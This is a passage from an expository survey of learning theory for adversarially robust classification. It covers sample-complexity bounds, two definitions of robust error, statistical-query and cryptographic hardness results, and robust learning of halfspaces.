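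They also proved that learners with access to the attacker's options only around the training examples can fail on problems that this learner solves without any examples. Adversarial training and their own 2019 method are both restricted in this way. In practice, defenders usually fix one budget for all images, so they could also use the attacker's options at test time, as randomised smoothing already does.

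But the graph is usually far too large to build, and it remained unclear how the new dimension compared with v. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times v. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved this in August 2026. In the realizable case, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. The learner uses bagging, a standard method from the 1990s. It runs robust empirical risk minimisation on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof that also covers the agnostic case. Its bounds match the known lower bounds for ordinary learning up to constant factors.

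In their argument for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on each subset of the m training examples and let the classifiers vote. An example is bad if it has a perturbation that most of the classifiers trained without it get wrong. They then fix one such perturbation for each of the q bad examples.

- At least half of the classifiers trained without a bad example are wrong on its perturbation, and these make up at least a quarter of all classifiers. By averaging, at least 1/16 of all classifiers are wrong on q/5 or more of the q perturbations.
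- A classifier trained on an example is right on all its perturbations. One that is wrong on r of them must therefore come from a subset that omits all r examples, and only a fraction 2^(−r) of the subsets do. So any single pattern of q/5 or more mistakes accounts for at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the classifiers.
- A class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different patterns of mistakes.

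Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v, which is false once q exceeds 60v. At most 60v of the m examples are bad, so the expected robust error on a new example is at most about 60v/m.

The exponential requirement has not disappeared completely. Training 2^m classifiers is infeasible, and although a random sample of them is enough, its size must be of order v\*. Montasser proved that learners that use robust empirical risk minimisation as a black box cannot avoid this. For some classes, any such learner fails if it makes fewer than v\* calls to the black box, however much data it has, whereas three calls are enough in ordinary learning.

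These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of about d, so a learner that must work for every distribution may need on the order of d examples, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues studied Gaussian clouds, a much easier case in which even robust learning needs far fewer than d examples.

### Two definitions of robust error

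All these theorems count a classifier as wrong if its answer on a perturbed input differs from the label of the original input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared this definition with another. Let c be the true labelling, h the classifier, and z any input within the budget of x:

constant in the ball = Pr[ there is a z with h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

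exact in the ball = Pr[ there is a z with h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

The definitions differ when a permitted change alters the correct label. Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the true label is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the true label, so the true rule has a robust error of 100% under the first definition. Under the second, its robust error is always zero. The same problem occurs with photographs, since some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. Under the first definition, labelling such an image correctly counts as an error. However, robust error is harder to measure under the second definition, because someone has to determine the correct label of every perturbed input.

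Gourdeau and colleagues preferred the exact definition, which makes robust learning for every distribution nearly impossible. Take two rules, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that copies the second, and data in which these two bits are always equal. No number of examples can show which rule is true. Both rules have zero ordinary error on this data, but an attacker who flips one of the two bits makes them disagree, so any classifier has a robust error of at least one half against one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to every class except trivial ones, which contain at most two classifiers, and these must disagree on every input. If the attacker can flip one bit, no nontrivial class can be learned robustly for all distributions from a number of examples polynomial in n, the number of input bits.

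The constant definition avoids this difficulty trivially. The learner only has to do about as well as the best rule in the class, and here an attacker who can flip one bit defeats both rules on every input, so any classifier satisfies the definition.

The researchers then fixed the distribution and studied a very simple class, monotone conjunctions. Such a rule checks some of the n input bits and outputs 1 if all of them are 1. When all strings are equally likely, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class robustly if the attacker can flip at most a constant times log n bits, but no polynomial number is enough if the number of flips grows any faster than log n.

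For example, take strings of 1,000 bits and two conjunctions of 60 bits each, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2^(−60), so the chance that any of a billion examples satisfies either one is about two in a billion. The learner almost certainly gets only examples labeled 0 and cannot tell which conjunction is the true rule. But more than half of all strings have at least 30 ones among the second conjunction's 60 bits. An attacker who can flip 30 bits can make these strings satisfy the second conjunction, almost always without satisfying the first. If a coin toss decides which conjunction is the true rule, the learner's expected robust error is over a quarter.

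This argument fails against a weaker attacker. If the conjunction is short, enough random strings satisfy it for the learner to identify it. If it is long, flipping a few bits rarely makes a string satisfy it, so a classifier that always outputs 0 does well.

The concentration argument for the existence of adversarial examples requires an adversary who can flip on the order of √n bits, far more than log n. That argument applies to every imperfect classifier, but in this case a perfectly robust classifier exists and the learner lacks the data to find it. A learner that can request labels for strings of its choice can identify the conjunction exactly and so classify robustly.

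Gourdeau and colleagues also showed a simple link between robustness and computing time that holds under both definitions. They start with any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, copy each input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the extra bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can corrupt that bit but cannot change the majority in any block of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

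### Computability, and what carries over to real networks

The learners of 2019 and 2022 are mathematical functions that a computer may not be able to compute. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) required the learner to be a program that always finishes. They found classes that no program can learn robustly, even though a program can learn them in the ordinary sense and some mathematical function can learn them robustly.

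In one example, the inputs are whole numbers, and the attacker may change 2i into the odd number 2j + 1 exactly when the i-th computer program halts within j steps. A learner can check any single change by running the program for j steps. But to know whether 2i can become an odd number at all, it would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This example rules out proper learners in the realizable case, and a similar one rules out all learners in the agnostic case. Digital images have finitely many possible pixel values, so the obstacle for them is computing time.

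Distribution-free bounds are also a poor guide to how many images a network needs. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. For the largest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, which has 316 million weights, guaranteeing 1% excess error would require tens of billions of examples even in the realizable case. Networks do well with far fewer because photographs are not a worst-case distribution. For the same reason, the 2026 theorems do not imply that robust learning on CIFAR-10 needs no extra data.

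The failure of proper learning is also hard to apply, because the proof uses a class designed to make proper learning fail. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any realistic family of networks behaves the same way. If one does, this could be one reason why adversarially trained networks fit their training images robustly but do badly on new ones.

The most practical suggestion in this work is to train several networks adversarially on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri pose as an open question whether this would improve robustness on new images. Their theorem assumes that each training run finds the classifier with the lowest robust training error, which adversarial training does not guarantee.

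## A task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues proved two theorems to support their argument that the obstacle is computation rather than data. If a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can usually find one from a moderate number of examples. But for some tasks that are trivial to learn in the ordinary sense, a broad class of algorithms, including gradient descent, would need exponential time to find a robust classifier. The 2019 conference version, with Yin Tat Lee as a fourth author, adds a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly if a cryptographic assumption holds.

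### What a learner with unlimited time can do

Suppose a learner has a finite list F of classifiers and knows that at least one of them has zero robust error. It checks every classifier against every training example and crosses off those that some change within the budget can fool. As in ordinary PAC learning, a bad classifier, here one with robust error above a, survives n examples with probability at most (1 − a)^n, which is less than e^(−an). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their chances, so

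Pr[some bad classifier survives] ≤ |F| · e^(−an)

This falls below 1/3 once n exceeds (ln|F| + 1.1)/a, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The full theorem also covers lists whose best classifier has some robust error δ. To come within δ′ of that error, the learner needs on the order of (δ + δ′)/δ′² · ln|F| examples.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the possible class centres are essentially the 2^d vectors whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. That makes ln|F| about 0.69d, so O(d) examples are enough. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and a robust error of 1%, the simple formula gives about 213,000 examples. Averaging the examples needs only on the order of √d of them in this model. The union bound has the advantage of not relying on the shape of the data, but the learner would be very slow because it would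 have to check about 10^925 classifiers.

Real tasks do not come with a finite list, so Bubeck and colleagues used a finite set of representative tasks, chosen so that every possible task is close to one of them. Two tasks count as close if their data distributions can be matched by moving a small share of the probability any distance and the rest a short distance. If each class of images comes from a neural network generator with m weights and ℓ layers, the logarithm of the number of representatives is of order mℓ, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and colleagues used such generators to show that if a robust classifier exists, the data needed to find it grow only polynomially. Fawzi and colleagues had used smooth generators to argue that robust classifiers may not exist.

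The theorem rules out an exponential need for data, but it does not show that existing datasets are large enough. For a generator with 10 million weights and 20 layers, the bound is billions of examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) go further, concluding from later work on sample complexity that any gap in difficulty between robust and ordinary learning must be computational. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data supports this conclusion if the learner must handle every distribution. For a particular distribution, there can still be a real gap in the data needed, as the Gaussian clouds show. A lack of data may well explain some of the errors on CIFAR-10, but probably not all of them.

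### Algorithms that see only averages

Bubeck and colleagues avoided unproved assumptions by proving hardness only for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which do not see individual training examples. Instead, the algorithm submits a function h that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of h over each class, with an error of up to τ. For example, h could be 1 if the top left pixel is bright and 0 otherwise. If that pixel is bright in 37% of the images in a class and τ = 0.01, the oracle may return any number from 0.36 to 0.38.

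A learner with real data can simulate the oracle by averaging h over about 1/τ² examples, the same conversion rate used in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016). A precision of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples, and T separate queries need at most roughly T/τ². Michael Kearns introduced the model as a way to design algorithms that tolerate noisy data (Reyzin, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, 2020). According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), he showed that many known learning algorithms could work with such averages instead of examples.

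Gradient descent fits the statistical query model because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. Each component of this gradient, after rescaling, is the answer to one query. Adversarial training also fits the model because the worst perturbation of an image depends only on that image and the current weights, so training still averages a fixed function over the data.

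*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that gradient descent matches the SQ model only for some combinations of numerical precision in the gradients and number of examples in each training step. If the steps use many examples and the arithmetic is coarse, gradient descent can learn exactly what SQ algorithms can. With few examples and very fine arithmetic, it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. This imitation needs a network designed for the purpose, so ordinary training probably stays close to the SQ model.

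Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, is the standard example of an algorithm outside the SQ model. Suppose that inputs are strings of n bits and that the label says whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd. Any two different candidate sets give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so averages over examples provide almost no information about which set is correct, and an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries. But each example is a linear equation about the secret set, and Gaussian elimination can quickly solve a little more than n such equations. If some labels are wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe the problem is then hard for every algorithm.

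### Hiding a robust feature from every average

The hard task extends a construction that Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart published in 2017. It starts with two distributions on the number line, A and B, which share no values but have the same averages of x, x², x³ and so on up to x^m. These averages are called moments, and they also agree with those of a standard Gaussian. For m = 2, let A be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let B be 0 with probability 2/3 and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each:

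| Average of | A | B | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A single value is enough to tell which distribution it came from, yet the first three powers have the same averages under both. For larger m, Bubeck and colleagues took the values of A from the zeros of the m-th Hermite polynomial and those of B from the zeros of the next one. Both distributions then match at least m moments, and their values stay at least about 1/√m apart. Bubeck and colleagues also blurred each value into a Gaussian of width about 1/m, narrow enough to leave a clear gap between A and B.

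The remaining steps turn these distributions into a classification task in d dimensions:

1. Pick k secret directions at right angles to each other. Together they span a secret k-dimensional subspace.
2. For an input of class 0, draw its coordinate along each secret direction from A. For class 1, draw these coordinates from B.
3. In all other directions, draw the coordinates from a standard Gaussian for both classes.
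4. Add one visible coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1.

An ordinary learner needs only the visible coordinate, since a threshold between 0 and ρ classifies every unchanged input correctly. An attacker who can change an input by more than ρ can erase the difference between the classes in that coordinate, so a robust classifier must use the secret subspace. A classifier that knows the secret directions can count how many of the k coordinates lie near values of A and how many lie near values of B. To change the result, the attacker must move most of the k coordinates by about 1/√m each, for a total ℓ2 change of order √(k/m).

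An example with one secret direction in 10,000 dimensions shows why averages do not reveal the subspace. If an algorithm examines another direction, chosen at random, the two directions typically have an inner product c of about 0.01. The data along the examined direction is therefore almost entirely Gaussian noise, with a small contribution from the secret coordinate. Its first m moments are Gaussian. The difference from a Gaussian starts with moment m + 1 and shrinks by a factor of c^(m+1). With m = 19, this factor is 10^(−40), so the algorithm gets no useful information about which direction to examine next.

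The full proof has to cover every possible query, including those that examine many directions at once. Bubeck and colleagues chose an exponentially large family of subspaces that are all nearly at right angles to each other. They measured how similarly two members P₁ and P₂ of the resulting family of distributions deviate from the Gaussian G:

χ(P₁, P₂) = ∫ P₁(x)P₂(x)/G(x) dx − 1

For different subspaces this number is at most about m^(O(k)) · d^(−Ω(m)), which is tiny when m is large enough compared with k, so any one query can detect only a very small fraction of the subspaces. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if both classes were plain Gaussians and stay within its allowed error. Until the algorithm has made exponentially many queries, it has probably learned nothing about the secret subspace.

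The visible coordinate does not help with this search, because it only reveals the label, and the learner already has the labels of its training data.

For any constant C, any sufficiently small ρ and large enough d, the theorem gives a family of tasks with these properties:

- Almost all inputs have a length of order √d.
- An efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs.
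- A classifier exists that withstands ℓ2 changes of size C on almost all inputs. With unlimited time, a learner can find one with a robust error of at most 1% from O(d) examples.
- For any budget above ρ, an SQ algorithm needs 2^(d^c) queries to reach a robust error of 1%, where c is a positive constant. This holds even if the oracle's error is as small as 2^(−d^c′) for another constant c′.

No polynomial number of examples could give averages that precise, so the bound also applies to learners with far better information than a real dataset provides. Reaching robust accuracy even slightly above chance requires exponentially many queries. The learner may have to withstand only a much weaker attacker than the best classifier does, because ρ can be arbitrarily small while C is large. Bubeck and colleagues could raise C to about (log d)^0.49 by allowing a less precise oracle. They also adapted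 the task to the ℓ∞ norm by applying a Hadamard transform, which spreads each coordinate evenly across all coordinates.

### How far the result carries over

The theorem is not evidence that photographs contain a secret subspace of this kind. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is. It therefore remains a conjecture that computational hardness explains why image classifiers are fragile.

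In the hard task, an efficient SQ algorithm can do no better than guessing once the attacker removes the visible coordinate. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training keeps about 74% accuracy under attack, so gradient descent evidently finds many robust features of photographs. Computational limits could still keep networks from finding the rest, but photographs would then have to be a mixture of easy and hard cases, which the theorem does not describe.

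The dimension is another difficulty. The distance between the classes is about √(k/m), and the proof works only if k stays below roughly m·log d/log m. If m = d^γ, the distance is at most about √(1/γ). A distance of 3 requires γ = 1/9, and in 3,072 dimensions m is then only about 2.4, if we ignore the unknown constants. Matching so few moments hides very little. Like the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, this theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, and we can learn little from it about images of a given size.

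The restriction to SQ algorithms is probably less serious. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that the task is hard for all algorithms, but they had reasons to believe it. One is that nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example and is not an SQ method, also seems to need exponentially many examples. This is because the distances from a new input to the two classes have almost the same distribution, again with many matching moments. They also noted that the only known problems with an exponential SQ lower bound and an efficient solution involved linear equations over finite fields, like the one with the secret set of bits, whereas their own task uses real numbers.

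*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) added another exception, an efficient algorithm for finding a secret direction in real-valued data when the values along it are discrete or almost discrete. Any d + 1 examples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their values along the secret direction must satisfy the same relation. If those values are whole numbers, the LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in a lattice, can recover them, and ordinary linear equations then give the direction. Another group independently found a similar algorithm at about the same time.

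The method does not break the hard task, because it tolerates only exponentially small deviations from the discrete values, of order 2^(−d) or less. The bumps of Bubeck and colleagues are vastly wider, at about 1/m. But the method shows that an SQ lower bound for real-valued data is weaker evidence of general hardness than it seemed in 2018, and that the blur in the construction is essential.

Better evidence came from cryptography. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) studied a close variant with equally spaced bumps. They proved that no efficient algorithm can solve it if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Their proof also covers several secret directions, which are needed to move the classes far enough apart for a robustness result. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) derived the problem's hardness directly from learning with errors, a standard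 assumption in cryptography.

### Halfspaces and other natural classes

The hard task might be only a curiosity if robust learning were easy for the classifiers people use. The simplest of these are halfspaces, or linear classifiers. If some halfspace withstands every attack on the data, an efficient algorithm can find one, as Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved for ℓ∞ attacks in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*. The worst attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, so the learner can write robustness on each training example as linear constraints and solve them all together.

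*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extended this to nearly any kind of attack. The learner only needs an efficient way to check whether the attacker can produce a given changed input and, if not, to find a plane that separates it from the inputs the attacker can produce. For attacks measured in an ℓp norm, the paper's algorithm also works when a random share of the labels is wrong.

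Quadratic classifiers compute a degree-2 polynomial of the input and output its sign. Ordinary learning is still easy, because one can treat each product of two coordinates as an extra coordinate and learn a linear classifier. But finding the worst ℓ∞ attack requires maximising a quadratic polynomial over a box. This task includes well-known hard problems, such as dividing the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

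Awasthi and colleagues proved that robust learning, like attacking, is computationally hard. Under standard assumptions from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a quadratic classifier with robust error below a constant such as 20%, even when a perfectly robust one exists. The learner can succeed if its classifier only has to withstand smaller perturbations than the best classifier can. Reducing the perturbation size by a factor of order √(log n) is enough, where n is the number of coordinates, and some reduction by a power of log n is unavoidable.

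Quadratic classifiers are a more natural example of the gap that Bubeck and colleagues were looking for, since nobody designed them to be hard. However, the hardness result holds for worst-case data and for proper learners, and an improper learner might avoid the problem.

Halfspaces also become hard to learn in the agnostic setting, where an arbitrary share of the labels may be wrong. Even ordinary learning is then intractable in the worst case, so Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) relaxed the goal in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. They scaled the inputs to length at most 1 in the attacker's norm and called the attacker's budget γ. The learner's error against an attacker with 90% of that budget may be, for instance, up to 1.1 times the best halfspace's error against an attacker with the full budget.

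Their algorithm builds on an older type of learner that corrects its halfspace after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on clean data. The new algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong and uses it to make the next correction. Some of these examples have wrong labels and would mislead the learner. But while the halfspace is clearly worse than the best one, a fixed share of its mistakes must be on clean examples. The probability that a run picks only clean examples is therefore exponentially small in M, and the algorithm repeats the process until one run succeeds.

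For ℓ2 attacks, M is of order 1/γ², and the running time is about 2^(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d. For ℓ∞ attacks, M is larger by a factor of log d, which raises the time to about d^(1/γ²). With γ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, and ignoring constants in the exponents, 2^(1/γ²) is about 10^30 and d^(1/γ²) is about 10^349. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can do much better in the ℓ∞ case, assuming that even approximately solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, ℓ∞ attacks, the usual choice in experiments, are harder to learn against than ℓ2 attacks in this setting. An earlier paper on ℓ2 attacks, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), left the complexity of improper learning open.

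The result on quadratic classifiers is better evidence than these bounds that robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning. Wrong labels already make ordinary learning of halfspaces hard, and without them both ordinary and robust learning are easy.

They also assume the worst possible inputs. Lange and Vasilyan allowed arbitrary labels but required the inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a cube. A halfspace is then naturally robust, because few inputs lie near its boundary. For a standard Gaussian and a plane through the centre, only about 8% of inputs are within 0.1 of the plane. But the fastest known learner for this setting outputs the sign of a fitted polynomial instead of a halfspace, and the boundary of such a classifier can pass close to a large share of the inputs.

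Lange and Vasilyan fixed this in two main steps. They first restricted the fit to polynomials whose answers rarely change under random noise. They then smoothed the resulting classifier by changing its answer wherever random noise would flip it too often. Their learner's ordinary error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and an ℓ2 attacker with budget r can flip its answer on a share of inputs of order r + ε. It runs in time about d^(1/ε²), the same as the non-robust method up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Both methods are impractical, because the exponent is about 100 for ε = 0.1.

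## Robustness barriers built from cryptography

The SQ theorem of Bubeck and colleagues does not cover algorithms that work on individual training examples, such as Gaussian elimination and the lattice algorithm LLL. In a noiseless case from *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), LLL also beats low-degree algorithms, another broad family for which theorists prove lower bounds. A lower bound for a restricted family therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm outside it.

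Theorists use reductions from cryptographic problems to prove barriers that apply to every efficient algorithm. The weakest assumption common in cryptography is that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. They can then use the generator to build a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the short secret key k.

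No efficient learner can predict such a function, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains. Nobody can predict real coin tosses, so a learner that did well on a few fresh examples would reveal that the answers came from F_k. All of this still depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, which *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) also had to make for its own hardness result.

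### A task built from a pseudorandom generator

About six months after the SQ theorem, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues built a much simpler hard task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). Class 0 inputs are random n-bit strings, and class 1 inputs are outputs of a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 bits to n.

For n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2^500 outputs among 2^1000 strings, and fewer than one string in a billion lies within 100 bit-flips of an output. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 50 flips of some output therefore withstands an attacker who can flip 50 bits. The number of flips it tolerates grows in proportion to n, which corresponds to a change of order √n in the ℓ2 norm. A change of that size is comparable to the distance between two inputs and far larger than the robust classifier in the SQ task could tolerate.

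However, this classifier would have to search through 2^500 outputs. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can do better than guessing, even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues realised that their list of four explanations had missed the possibility that a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run.

Researchers wanted a robust classifier that runs quickly but is infeasible to learn, so they used a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets anyone who holds it recognise the generator's outputs. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator of 1986 uses a number N, the product of two large primes. It starts from a square modulo N and repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, outputting 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even.

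With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting number of 9, the square roots modulo N are 3, 25, 52 and 74, of which only 25 is itself a square modulo N. The next two roots chosen this way are 16 and 4, and the last binary digits of 25, 16 and 4 give the output 1, 0, 0. Each input of class 1 consists of a starting number followed by its output. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the roots and check the bits, and a long random string almost never passes. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can tell the two classes apart if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, which says that recognising squares modulo N is infeasible for anyone who does not know the factors. A learner with unlimited time needs only O(n) examples to find the primes.

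As in the SQ task, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy, and an attacker can erase it.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan pointed out that the check works only if the starting number is intact. If an attacker flips one bit and turns 9 into 8, which has no square root modulo 77, knowing the primes no longer helps directly. The classifier can try undoing every possible combination of flips, but a 1,000-bit string has about 170 million combinations of up to three flips and more than 10^23 of ten. The efficient classifier is therefore robust only to a constant number of flips. Whether the primes can help against more is an open question, related to an old problem in computational number theory. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged this flaw in their 2019 conference paper and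 noted that an error-correcting code would fix it.

### A label that survives the attack

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, so the decoder can correct any single flip by majority vote. Degwekar and colleagues combined error-correcting codes with pseudorandom functions.

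Suppose that a secret table F assigns a bit to each of the eight strings of three bits. To make an input of class 1:

1. Pick a random string x, such as 101, and look up F(x). Suppose it is 1.
2. Write x followed by the opposite of F(x), which gives 1010. For class 0, the last bit would be F(x) itself, giving 1011.
3. Repeat each bit three times: 111 000 111 000.
4. Put the label in front: 1 111 000 111 000.

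An ordinary learner only has to read the first bit. An attacker allowed one flip can change that bit, which gives 0 111 000 111 000. A classifier that has the table ignores the first bit and decodes the rest to 1010. It looks up F(101) = 1, which differs from the last bit, so it correctly answers class 1. A classifier without the table can also decode the message, but it can't determine whether a final 0 means class 0 or class 1.

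With only eight strings, a learner would soon fill in the table from its training examples. Degwekar and colleagues therefore used long strings and replaced the table with a pseudorandom function F_k. If x has 256 bits, a learner almost never sees the same x twice. To beat guessing after the attacker has erased the label bit, the learner would have to predict F_k on new strings, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist, although classification is fast for anyone who has the key.

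They also needed a better code than a repetition code like that of Gourdeau and colleagues, which withstands changes to only about one bit in 2n for an n-bit message. Better codes correct errors in an eighth of all bits and lengthen the message by only a constant factor. The resulting task has an efficient classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the input, yet no efficient learner can do better than guessing against an attacker who flips a single bit.

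### When no efficient robust classifier exists

A truly random table with 2^n entries has no short key. Such a table is average-case hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can predict its entries noticeably better than guessing, because there are far more tables than short programs. Degwekar and colleagues replaced F_k with such a table and obtained a task that has a robust classifier but no efficient robust classifier. This result needs no unproved assumption.

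However, nobody can efficiently produce the data either. The remedy uses a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of n bits, and a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but infeasible to predict from f(x). The encoded message is f(x) followed by b(x) or its opposite. Whoever makes the data picks x first and can then easily compute both parts. The classifier sees only f(x) and would have to predict b(x) from it. This version again depends on a cryptographic assumption.

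If an efficient robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn, someone who knows the key can supply it, whereas neither better training nor outside help can produce one that doesn't exist. For photographs, it seems unlikely that no such classifier exists, since people recognise objects quickly and, as far as anyone can tell, robustly.

### Learning parity with noise

A label bit at the front of every input looks contrived, so Degwekar and colleagues also built a task without one. It depends on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding a secret set of bit positions from examples of their parity, some of which are wrong. The best known algorithm takes about 2^(n/log n) time for a secret of n bits.

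Class 0 contains the strings of 8n bits that pass a fixed list of parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones in certain positions. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can quickly learn to separate the classes with Gaussian elimination, and can even generate new examples of both. If an attacker flips a few random bits, elimination fails. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient learner can distinguish attacked strings of either class from random strings.

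The robust classifier has a secret list of n sparse checks, each covering the same small, odd number of positions. Unmodified strings of class 0 pass every check, while those of class 1 fail every check because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity. Each bit the attacker flips affects only the few checks that include it.

For n = 900, the strings have 7,200 bits and each check covers nine positions. Any one bit almost certainly appears in at most nine checks. An attacker who flips 30 bits can therefore change at most 270 of the 900 results, and the majority still gives the right class. For the problem to be hard, n would have to be much larger. To hide the sparse checks, the task's designer adds a random combination of other checks to each one, and undoing this is itself an LPN problem.

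This classifier tolerates only about √n flips, whereas one with unlimited time could tolerate changes to a fixed share of the bits, such as a tenth. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no short secret helps against an attacker who can change that many bits, however long the secret took to prepare. If this assumption holds, no efficient robust classifier exists for a similar task. They also give a version based on learning with errors, which replaces bits with larger whole numbers and measures the attacker's changes in the ℓ∞ norm.

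### How a hard task would produce cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues then proved a converse. One-way functions exist if an efficient program can produce examples of two classes, some robust classifier exists for them (however slow), and one efficient attacker keeps every efficiently learned classifier close to guessing.

The proof applies the attacker to examples of both classes. The robust classifier can still tell the attacked classes apart, so their distributions differ greatly, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. The function that turns a bit b and some random choices into an attacked example of class b is easy to compute, but anyone who could invert it would usually recover b and so identify the class. A standard argument turns this idea into a one-way function.

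The argument still works if efficient learners partly succeed. For example, if the robust classifier is right on 90% of attacked examples, the researchers' condition is met as long as no efficient learner exceeds about 82%.

Some tasks would also provide a form of public-key encryption. If a learner can generate new examples of both classes, anyone can encrypt a bit b by drawing an example of class b and applying the attack, and the owner of the robust classifier can decrypt it by classifying the result. The LPN task works this way, and its hardness proof is the same as the security proof of an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. The encryption is useful only if someone can create the task and its robust classifier together, which is not possible when the task comes from nature.

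Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, since a task of this kind either has an efficient robust learner or can be used to build new cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded public-key encryption, or even a one-way function. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, one can be learned efficiently, and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Bubeck and colleagues had listed this as their fourth explanation but argued for the third.

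### Why this is weak evidence about photographs

Nobody has built a one-way function or an encryption scheme from a photograph-recognition task. This fits the optimistic reading, but cryptographers have had little reason to try, because they already have faster and better-studied functions. The converse also holds only under conditions that real image tasks may not meet.

One condition is that an efficient program must produce the examples, whereas photographs come from cameras. This condition is necessary because the task with the random table meets all the others without any assumption. If it were dropped, the theorem would imply that one-way functions exist, which is a famous open problem. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) met a similar difficulty in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They studied attacks that fool every efficient defender with inputs that look like ordinary data,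 and proved that any such attack yields two very different distributions that are computationally indistinguishable. But sampling from these distributions requires access to the original task, so the usual construction of a pseudorandom generator does not automatically apply. Image generators may come closer to meeting the theorem's condition, at least for tasks defined on their own output.

The theorem also requires a single attacker that defeats every learned classifier, such as the attacker that always erases the label bit. The strongest attacks on neural networks are instead tailored to one model and use its gradients. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against tailored attacks implies that any cryptography exists. They can combine such attacks into one that defeats every classifier up to a given running time. However, the combined attack may need more time than the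 classifiers it defeats, and an attack that does is not enough to build a one-way function.

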